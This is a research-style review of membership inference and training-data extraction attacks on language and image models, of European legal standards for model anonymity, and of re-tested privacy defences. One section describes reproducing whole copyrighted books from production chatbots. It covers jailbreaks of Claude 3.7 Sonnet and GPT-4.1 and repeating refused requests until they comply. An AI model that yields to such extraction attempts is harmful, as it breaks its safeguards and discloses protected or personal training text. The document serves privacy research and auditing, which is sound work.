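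Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested whether earlier attacks had failed because they were weak or because membership is inherently hard to detect in large language models. They pre-trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest attacks known.

### How the likelihood ratio attack works

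Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, in 2021. The attacker must be able to read the target model's loss on a text, and must know the target's design and training method well enough to imitate them. The version that Hayes and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of texts that includes the ones to be tested, and train each reference model on a random half of it. Each text is then in the training data of about half the models.
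2. Measure every reference model's loss on one text, and separate the losses of the models that trained on it from the losses of those that did not.
3. Fit a bell curve to each group of losses.
4. Measure the target's loss on the text, and divide the height of the "trained on it" curve at that point by the height of the "not trained on it" curve. This is the likelihood ratio.
5. Call the text a member if the ratio is above a threshold, which the attacker sets using known non-members so that the attack wrongly flags only a chosen share of them.

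Suppose the models that trained on a text have an average loss of 2.90 on it, the others average 3.00, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. The target's loss is 2.92, which is 0.4 standard deviations from the members' average and 1.6 from the non-members' average. The height of a bell curve is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2) at *z* standard deviations from its centre, so the ratio is

exp(−0.08) / exp(−1.28) = 0.923 / 0.278 ≈ 3.3

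The target's loss is 3.3 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it didn't. An attacker who started at even odds should now put the probability of membership at 77%, and one who thought only a tenth of the candidate texts were members should put it at 27%.

Now suppose the target has a loss of 0.80 on a standard copyright notice. The simple loss attack would rank the notice as far more likely to be a member, because 0.80 is much lower than 2.92. But if models average 0.80 when they have trained on the notice and 0.81 when they have not, with the same standard deviation of 0.05, the likelihood ratio is only 1.02. LiRA compares the target's loss on a text with other models' losses on the same text, which removes the differences in predictability between texts that obscured membership in the attacks that use less compute.

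### Results after one pass over the data

Hayes and colleagues trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The texts came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and averaged about 400 tokens. The largest training sets held about 50 million texts, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended that ratio in 2022 as the best use of a fixed computing budget, so researchers call such models compute-optimal. The attack used 128 reference models, about 64 of which had trained on any given text.

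| Parameters | Training tokens, approximately | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.9 billion | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

All the scores are above chance but below 0.7. If the two bell curves were equally wide and the same distance apart for every text, an AUC of 0.699 would correspond to a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap in the worked example was 2 standard deviations, so the curves for a typical real text overlap far more.

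The low scores at 489 million and 1,018 million parameters are weak evidence that larger models are safer. In two experiments, 140-million-parameter models scored 0.678 and 0.573 after one pass over the same amount of data. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between runs and to very different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. A gap of 0.1 can therefore arise between models of the same size. When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

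### Evidence that earlier attacks were too weak

The clearest evidence comes from varying the number of reference models used to attack the same 140-million-parameter model. Going from one reference model of each kind (trained on the text and not trained on it) to eight of each raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, to 0.678. These percentages imply an AUC of about 0.56 with one reference model of each kind, close to what Duan and colleagues got on most sources with a single borrowed reference model. A tester who stopped at one of each would have reported a result near chance, even though a stronger attack could tell better than chance which texts the model was trained on. Adding reference models beyond 64 of each kind brought little improvement, and doubling from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by just 0.2%.

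The attack's other settings also made a large difference. With 128 reference models in total, LiRA scored 0.678 when it used the loss but 0.576 when it used the model's raw output scores (logits). RMIA, a rival attack designed to need fewer reference models, scored 0.643 with four of each kind, compared with 0.594 for LiRA. With 64 of each kind, LiRA scored higher, with 0.678 compared with 0.658 for RMIA.

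Weak attacks explain some of the earlier failures, but perhaps not all. Hayes and colleagues did not run LiRA on the Pythia models, which had trained on much more text, so we can't tell from their results how much a stronger attack would have raised the near-chance score on those models.

### The effect of repeated training

LiRA was much more successful when models were trained on the same texts more than once. Its AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass over the full training set. When Hayes and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same but used two passes over half the data, the AUC was 0.744.

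They also trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over about 7 million texts. Its AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. With only about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1.0 after 13. As a positive control, these runs show that LiRA can identify nearly every member when training leaves a strong trace, so its modest scores after one pass aren't the result of a broken attack.

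A higher AUC did not always mean more confident identifications, though. At the lowest false positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

Even with a single training pass, the attack's success depended on the amount of data. For 140-million-parameter models trained on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. Removing duplicates, which made up about 4% of C4, changed the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680. Hayes and colleagues say that stricter removal still needs testing.

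### Decisions that change when the model is retrained

To see how stable the decisions about individual texts were, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 524,288 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the texts. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The AUC varied little between copies, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

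Many of the attack's decisions on individual texts did change. If the attack calls a text a member in a fraction θ of the copies, it gives different answers on two randomly chosen copies with probability 2θ(1 − θ). This "flip rate" is 0 when the answer is the same for every copy and 0.5 when the answers split evenly. Hayes and colleagues counted a decision as indistinguishable from a coin flip if the attack called the text a member in 52 to 75 of the 127 copies, the range in which a standard statistical test cannot reject a fair coin.

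At a false positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members had coin-flip decisions. Including other highly unstable decisions, with a flip rate of at least 0.4, raised the figure to 39.8%. The share of correct identifications that behaved like coin flips fell as the threshold became stricter, from 33.5% at a false positive rate of 1% to 15.4% at 0.1% and 5.8% at 0.01%.

The order of the training texts may be part of the reason. In a related experiment, texts that a model trained on late were easier to identify than those it trained on early, which it had probably begun to forget. Changing the seed moves texts earlier or later in training.

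Hayes and colleagues conclude that a "member" verdict on such a text has "about the same evidential weight as a coin toss". That is too strong for judging whether one particular model trained on the text. A coin toss would also flag half the non-members, whereas the attack, at the 2% threshold, flagged 23.5% of members and 2% of non-members. A flag is therefore nearly 12 times as likely for a member. Only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip decisions, so very few texts are flagged half the time when the model has not trained on them.

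The flip rate measures whether a result would be repeated if the developer retrained the model. That matters to a researcher who wants to know which texts a training method exposes, but it is less reassuring to someone whose record an attacker has correctly identified in the one model the developer released. Hayes and colleagues recognise this difference, and describe the flip rate as a diagnostic that an attacker with a single target could not compute.

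### How far the ceiling extends

Hayes and colleagues treat their scores as "an upper bound on the accuracy that weaker, more feasible attacks can achieve". Elsewhere in the paper they limit this claim to the setting they tested, which is important because they measured the bound rather than proved it.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a reason to expect attacks that use less compute to do no better than LiRA. It states that the likelihood ratio gives the best possible trade-off between true and false positives for a given measurement, provided the attacker knows both curves exactly. LiRA only estimates the curves, and it reduces each text to one number, the average loss. The lemma therefore doesn't cover attacks that use other information, such as Min-K% Prob, the neighbourhood attack or Makhija and colleagues' analysis of internal activity. The first two did poorly on Pythia, but the large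 difference between loss and logits shows how much the choice of measurement can matter.

The models were also small. Leading language models have far more than 1 billion parameters, and developers now often use much more training data per parameter. The smallest OLMo 2 model, for example, trained on about 200 times as many tokens per parameter as the models in the main experiment. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, more data eventually made members harder to identify, but a larger model trained on the same data made them easier to identify. Their results don't settle which effect is stronger when a model has both far more parameters and far more training data.

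The ceiling of 0.7 applies to web pages that a model was trained on in a single pass. It is a poor guide to small datasets that developers repeat or add late in training, because Hayes and colleagues found that texts were easier to identify when they appeared several times or near the end of training.

Finally, the ceiling is an average across texts, and the attack works better on some than on others. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models with 140 million parameters on random halves of 16.8 million texts, and attacked each model. On average, the attack recognised a text in 54.3% of the models that had trained on it, but in more than 60% for a substantial number of texts. Longer texts and texts with unusual words tended to be easier to recognise.

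### The argument that the threat is small

Two recent papers argue that researchers and regulators overestimate the danger of membership inference. They share an author, so they are not fully independent. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, set out five conditions that must all hold before an attack counts as a real threat:

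- **Sensitive disclosure:** the training data must cover a whole population, the people who match what the attacker knows must not have differing values for the confidential attribute, and the attacker's prior knowledge must be plausible.
- **No overfitting:** the model's accuracy on its training data must be at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
- **A competitive model:** its accuracy must be within 5% of the best available, since developers are unlikely to deploy anything worse.
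- **Reliable inference:** the attack must find some members with almost no false positives, and at least 95% of the records it flags must be members when only 10% of candidates are.
- **Reasonable cost:** an attack that requires two or more extra models counts as expensive.

They reviewed influential attacks on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and found that none posed a meaningful threat under these conditions. They also cited earlier work in which LiRA's performance collapsed once testers prevented overfitting, set thresholds without knowing the target's members, and assumed that members were rare. The records LiRA identified varied between runs, much as Hayes and colleagues found.

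Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, explains the population requirement with an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether a model was trained on data about her neighbour, Neil. Alice knows a few facts about Neil, such as his age and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record could belong to someone else with the same age and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that his data were used. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knew before the attack that Neil was included. She might still hope to learn his income, but she can't be certain of it if several matching records show different incomes.

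Domingo-Ferrer is motivated partly by the drawbacks of privacy defences. He writes that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more at settings that give meaningful protection, and he worries that European rules push developers towards such defences without good evidence of the risk.

The requirement that inference be reliable is a useful check on Hayes and colleagues' results, although Jebreel and colleagues designed it for classifiers. They calculate precision, the share of flagged records that are members, as

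precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where *p* is the share of candidates that are members, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On the compute-optimal model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members. Members made up half the pool. If they had made up only a tenth, there would have been nine non-members for each member, and the precision would have fallen from 71% to about 22%. Even the attack's most confident verdicts were therefore far from the 95% standard, which supports the view that the threat is small for ordinary pre-training.

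The attack passes the same test on the 302-million-parameter models trained on 524,288 texts. It found 2.7% of members, about 14,000 texts, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and the formula gives a precision of 97%. But those models had less than one training token per parameter, so they would probably fail the requirement to be competitive. An attacker would also need many known non-members to set such a strict threshold accurately. The result matters more to developers who train a large model on a small private dataset than to those who pre-train on the web.

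### Conflicts with a worst-case view of privacy

A worst-case analysis measures how much any attacker could learn about any person in the data. Jebreel and colleagues instead ask whether a realistic attacker could reach a near-certain conclusion. They write that an effective attack should significantly shift the attacker's beliefs, but then require the inference to be unequivocal, which is a much higher standard. In the worked example, LiRA raised the probability of membership from 10% to 27%. That wouldn't meet their standard, but an insurer or employer might act on it if the training data came from patients with a serious illness. Differential privacy limits such shifts in belief, even those well short of certainty.

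The population requirement also decides much of the question by definition. Jebreel and colleagues accept that an attacker can learn something new about membership when the data cover only part of a population, but argue that the attacker can't then infer any confidential attribute with certainty. When the data cover everyone, membership is already known. Under this argument, no attack, however accurate, can both reveal something new about membership and let the attacker infer a confidential attribute with certainty.

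Plausible deniability is strongest when the attacker knows only a few common facts, as Alice does. It is much weaker when the attacker has the exact text of a private email or a complete medical record, because few other people could account for the match. Domingo-Ferrer also acknowledges that membership alone reveals the diagnosis when everyone in a dataset has the same disease.

The two approaches also differ on cost. Jebreel and colleagues base their limit on the European Union's data protection law, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This is sensible for ranking everyday risks, but a fixed limit of one extra model ignores how much that model costs to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training 128 copies of the largest model in the main experiment would take about two weeks on 100 A100 processors running at 40% of their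 peak speed. That is a serious expense for an individual but not for a large company or a government, and the attacker could use the same reference models to test every text in the pool. For a leading model trained on trillions of tokens, almost no one could afford the same attack.

The sharpest disagreement is over unusual records. Domingo-Ferrer objects that tests using random canaries overstate the privacy risk, because the canaries are likely to be outliers, which are easy to detect. This criticism is fair if the aim is to estimate the risk to a typical person, but a worst-case guarantee has to protect people with unusual records too.

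## Books extracted from language models, and privacy rules that rely on failed attacks

An attacker who runs a membership test already has the text and wants to know whether the model trained on it. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce the text. A successful extraction also shows that the model trained on the text, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage word for word otherwise. But a failed extraction doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data, and a near-chance membership score doesn't show that extraction will fail.

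### Why the two attacks can disagree

To copy a passage exactly, a model must get every token right, so the probability of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

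Membership inference can work with far less memorization than extraction needs. In the worked example of the likelihood ratio attack, a loss of 2.92 was enough to suggest membership in the training data. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a probability of only about 5% on average, so the probability of 50 correct tokens in a row is below 10⁻⁶³.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their study with thousands of reference models, ran both attacks on the same texts. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 of them members, gave the 140-million-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. For the most extractable member, this was about 1 in 100,000. The number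 of attempts *n* needed for a 90% chance of at least one success at probability *p* comes from

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.9, so *n* ≈ 2.3/*p*

which gives about 230,000 attempts. Membership inference can therefore succeed on texts that are practically impossible to extract. Hayes and colleagues also report that the two kinds of vulnerability are uncorrelated, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared only the texts with the highest membership scores, and in a small model that had memorised almost none of them word for word.

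Averaging can produce the opposite mismatch, in which a membership attack appears to fail even though the model has memorised some passages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages that Cooper and colleagues sampled from Books3. Suppose a membership attack recognised every one of those passages and guessed at random on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.006 × 1 + 0.994 × 0.5, or 0.503. The difference from 0.5 would be too small to detect on a benchmark with a standard error of 0.013, like the one Wang and colleagues built. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% would be more informative, since it would be about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But in a sample of 1,000 members, that would mean only about seven correct identifications instead of one.

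### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by the authors suing Meta. For each book they calculated coverage, the share of its characters that fall within a 50-token passage the model would reproduce with a given probability. The table shows coverage for two books and three models, all trained on Books3.

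| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Larger models generally memorised more, but the two Llama models are almost the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. Newer Llama versions tended to memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Memorisation also varied between models from different developers. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3. For most of the 200 books, even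 Llama 3.1 70B had coverage below 2%.

A low figure could also reflect a weak test. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts did not make every text extractable, and they produced no false positives on a 2025 novel used as a negative control.

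These tests also complicate the court's finding in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of most plaintiffs' books, but most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates. The court's conclusion is therefore much better supported for Kadrey's novel than for Coates's book. The tests don't settle whether the memorised text matters legally. Someone using this method to copy a book would already need much of it to supply the prompts, and might need up to about 1,000 attempts for each passage.

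### Books in production models

Models that companies offer to the public are harder to test because developers train them to refuse some requests and add filters that block copyrighted output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak.

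To measure how much they had recovered, Ahmed and colleagues searched the output for passages that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. They joined matches separated by only a few words and discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words, so that chance resemblances and common phrases would not count. The results for the best run of each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

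| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | none | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | none | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues also recovered more than 94% of each of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most of their other experiments, they recovered 10% or less. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they got from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012. It also failed on all four for a novel published in July 2025, which they included as a negative control because it was too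 recent to be in the training data.

The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so their results show that extraction is possible but not how common it is. They also used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these figures.

The low figure for GPT-4.1, 4.0%, shows that a failed attack can be poor evidence of what a model has memorised, because the figure partly measured refusals. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again at each chapter and repeated requests that the model had refused, they recovered more text.

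Neither study reports a membership inference test on the models that reproduced books, so neither shows a model passing such a test and then reproducing a whole book. Ahmed and colleagues could see only the production models' responses, not the token probabilities that low-compute membership attacks require. They argue that long, nearly exact passages are themselves proof of membership. The closest overlap is Pythia 12B, on which Duan and colleagues' membership attacks had performed near chance for most sources. Cooper and colleagues found that it had memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*, but Duan and colleagues had tested it on other kinds of text, not on Books3.

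### When a model counts as anonymous in European law

Failed extraction helped the developers in the American copyright cases. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in both US rulings so far found that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works. A German court ruled differently in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, holding that both a model's memorised text and its outputs can be infringing copies. That ruling is under appeal.

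Under European privacy law, the developer has to produce the evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, its developer can distribute it without the GDPR applying to the model itself. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, when such a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

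The EDPB rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Whoever assesses the model must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology.

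This standard covers every person, so an average such as an AUC near 0.5 can't satisfy it alone. But it counts only the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, which might exclude an attack that requires thousands of newly trained models. An attack that requires only a few dollars' worth of queries would be much harder to dismiss. The book studies show how little an extraction attempt can cost, but they don't show that the same models would reveal personal data, which nobody in those studies tried to extract.

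The EDPB lists several attacks that developers could test against:

- membership inference, and attribute inference, which aims to deduce a fact about a person;
- exfiltration and regurgitation of training data;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which work back from a model towards the data it trained on.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells authorities to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests, but sets no minimum number of attempts and no maximum success rate. It says that if a model withstands the leading known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. The EDPB's list of evidence also includes the choice of training data and the use of differential privacy, and no single item on the list is conclusive.

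The amount of testing required depends on who can use the model. Authorities may expect more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use. They should also look at who ran the tests, when, how and to what extent. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that reports only that its attacks failed therefore takes a legal risk.

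The EDPB's opinion is less clear about a model like the one Hayes and colleagues tested, where an attacker can sometimes tell whether a text was in the training data but can't realistically extract it. The opinion's two conditions concern obtaining personal data, yet it includes membership inference among the relevant attacks. Membership alone could be personal data when it reveals a diagnosis.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026, may help to settle such cases. It updates the 2014 guidance on which the opinion relies. Data count as anonymous if no one could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If any of these is possible, further analysis is needed. To count against anonymity, an attack should give an answer precise and reliable enough for someone to single out a person and treat them differently,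 so an attack only slightly better than chance might not count. Under the draft, the same data can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has more information or better means of identifying people, so one organisation's failed attack may not settle the question for another. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

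### How France applies the opinion

The French data protection authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into practical advice for developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). In most cases, developers who claim a model is anonymous will need to attack it. CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. It warns that resistance to one technique does not imply resistance to another, even within the same type of attack. A few quick prompts that make a generative model repeat training data show that it memorises, but the model may still have memorised data if those prompts fail.

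CNIL also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. A developer who adds strong protections, such as output filters, to a model that contains personal data may be able to argue that people who use the complete system are not processing that data. The developer must then test the complete system in every case. These tests need to be demanding, because in the experiments with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both systems at first refused to reproduce text that the models had memorised.

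Developers do not yet have a standard set of tests for this purpose. CNIL and three French partners planned an 18-month project, called PANAME, to build a shared software library for privacy tests. At least part of the library would be open source.

To decide whether a model needs attack tests, CNIL tells developers to look for warning signs, including duplicated records, a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. The absence of these signs doesn't rule out memorisation. One sign can be enough to require a test, as in CNIL's example of a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' locations, medical histories and habits. If only a few patients come from some areas, their records are unusual. Models tend to memorise rare records first, so the model's predictions could reveal whether those patients have cancer.

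## Five privacy defences re-tested on the most exposed records

A developer who adds a defence against membership inference has to decide whose exposure to measure. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defences for image classifiers. In a standard test, averaged over ordinary images, the attack identified between 1.3% and 6.8% of members of the training set at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they planted unusual images and adapted the attack to the defence where necessary, it identified between 28.5% and 74.1% of the planted members.

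### The defences and the evidence for them

A classifier gives each possible label a confidence score, and it tends to be more confident about images it trained on. The five defences try to remove that difference, or to keep the final model away from the private images:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident. It then replaces the scores the model reports with random ones that keep the labels in the same order.
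- RelaxLoss prevents the model from fitting its training data too closely. If the loss falls below a set level, the next training step pushes it back up.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them. For each image, the final model imitates only models that never trained on it.
- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains one model on the private images and a second on artificial images that the first has labelled.
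- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on images without labels, then adds a simple classifier that learns from the labels. Aerni and colleagues tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

None of the five defences comes with a proof that covers the finished model, so the case for them depends on attacks failing. The HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA papers reported a better balance of privacy and accuracy than differentially private training, but that comparison does not guarantee privacy. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier membership test of DFKD, which some papers had argued was private because its artificial images did not look like the real ones. Self-supervised learning is not primarily a privacy method, but Aerni and colleagues included it to show how a standard attack can miss a leak.

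They found three faults in how researchers test such defences. The tests averaged the attack's success over a whole dataset. Many used attacks that were weak or ignored how the defence worked. The tests also compared the defences with poor versions of differentially private training. No earlier evaluation of these defences included a differentially private model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

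### "Name and shame"

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with averages by describing an absurd defence. The developer picks one record in advance, and the model outputs only 1 if that record was in the training data and 0 if not. This completely exposes one person but reveals nothing about anyone else.

Suppose a tester tries to attack it, using 25,000 members (including the chosen record) and 25,000 non-members. The attacker is certain about one member and guesses at random on everyone else. In general, if a fraction *f* of members is fully exposed and the attacker guesses on the rest, then

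AUC = *f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + *f*/2

With 2% of members exposed, the AUC is only 0.51. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of α is *f* + (1 − *f*)α, which makes the same leak much easier to see:

| Members fully exposed | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Members flagged, out of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1% | 250 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 2.98% | 745 |
| One record | 0.50002 | 1.004% | 251 |

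The number of flagged members would vary by about 16 from one test to the next by chance, so a count of 745 is clearly more than guessing would produce, while 251 is consistent with guessing. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, since at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attacker flags 26 members and guessing would flag 25.

The true positive rate, even at a low false positive rate, measures the share of members an attacker can identify. A developer could improve the score by adding well-protected records, without protecting the exposed person any better. To find a single exposed record, a tester has to train the model many times and follow each record separately.

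### One photograph in 20,000 models

Aerni and colleagues did this with 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used 64 of the classifiers as reference models and attacked the other 19,936 with LiRA, which compares a target model with reference models trained with and without the record.

They first scored the attack in the usual way. For each target, they set one threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the non-members. On average, this threshold caught 4% of the members.

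Then they scored each photograph separately. About half the target models had trained on any given photograph. For each photograph, they set a threshold at which the attack wrongly flagged it as training data in at most 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it, or about 10 models. For the most exposed photograph, the attack correctly flagged it in 99.9% of the models that had trained on it.

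The most exposed photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd. They included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. A model can't learn from other photographs that one of people should be labelled "truck", so it can only give that label confidently if it has memorised the photograph.

### Planted images as a substitute

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they test. Aerni and colleagues therefore looked for a set of canaries that would behave like the most exposed photograph. Pooling the 500 most exposed natural photographs didn't work, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. The attack identified 63% of them, well below 99.9%.

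Instead, they took 500 random photographs, gave each a random wrong label, and put each of these "canaries" in the training data of half of the 64 models they trained. Random labels also mean that learning one canary doesn't help the model with the others. If the canaries were 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats are sometimes on land, and none of the pictures would be unusual any more.

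The attack targeted each of the 64 models in turn, using the other 63 as reference models. That gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% meant wrongly labelling 16 non-members as members. On undefended models, the attack worked almost as well on these canaries as on the most exposed natural photograph.

### What the stronger tests found

Aerni and colleagues rebuilt every defence and tuned its privacy settings while keeping accuracy at or above 88%. They compared the defences with DP-SGD, the usual method of differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. They used so little noise that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless, and treated DP-SGD as another defence without a proof. The first two columns of figures show true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

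| Method | Ordinary images, standard LiRA | Planted images, strongest attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, most noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
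| DP-SGD, less noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The undefended model is a positive control, and the attack found every planted member in it. DFKD had the best average score of the five defences but one of the worst scores on planted images, so the average scores were wrong both in size and in how they ranked the defences. For RelaxLoss and DFKD, both columns used the LiRA attack, so the whole increase came from testing different records.

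The choice of attack also affected the results for HAMP. LiRA relies on confidence scores, which HAMP scrambles, but HAMP leaves the top label unchanged, so Aerni and colleagues tried an attack that uses only labels. They made 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image and recorded whether the model labelled each one correctly, which is more likely if it trained on the original. On ordinary images, this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA did. But LiRA found over twice as many planted members when they removed the scrambling step, so a better label-based attack might find more than 28.5%.

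Self-supervised learning has a stage that trains the network, without labels, to produce similar representations of altered copies of an image. The attack had to target this stage, so Aerni and colleagues measured how similar the representations were. For MoCo, this raised the true positive rate on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%. Mislabelled images would not have worked as canaries because this stage doesn't use labels, so they planted photographs from ImageNet, a different collection, and reached 65.0%. This attack needs direct access to the inner network, while the attacks on the other defences used only the model's output, so the figures for self-supervised learning assume a more powerful attacker.

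SELENA comes with a proof that its group of models reveals nothing about whether an image was in the training data if the attacker asks only about that image. The proof doesn't cover similar images. Suppose the training data contain a bird wrongly labelled "airplane" and a near-copy of it. When the final model trains on the near-copy, it may imitate models that trained on the wrong label and pick up the mistake. LiRA found 13.8% of mislabelled images when they had no duplicate, 52.7% when each had a duplicate that was in the training data half the time, and 99.7% when the duplicate was always there.

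The designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found several near-duplicates with conflicting labels in CIFAR-10, but no pair in which both copies were mislabelled. They acknowledge that the setting behind the 99.7% figure is not entirely realistic.

DP-SGD was the best defence at about 88% accuracy, where the attack found roughly a tenth as many planted members as it did with HAMP. DP-SGD still did well at 91% accuracy, but at 91.8% it exposed 63.2% of planted members, while SELENA was more accurate and exposed fewer of them. Aerni and colleagues suggest that very high accuracy may require some memorisation, because a model may be able to label rare images correctly only by remembering similar ones.

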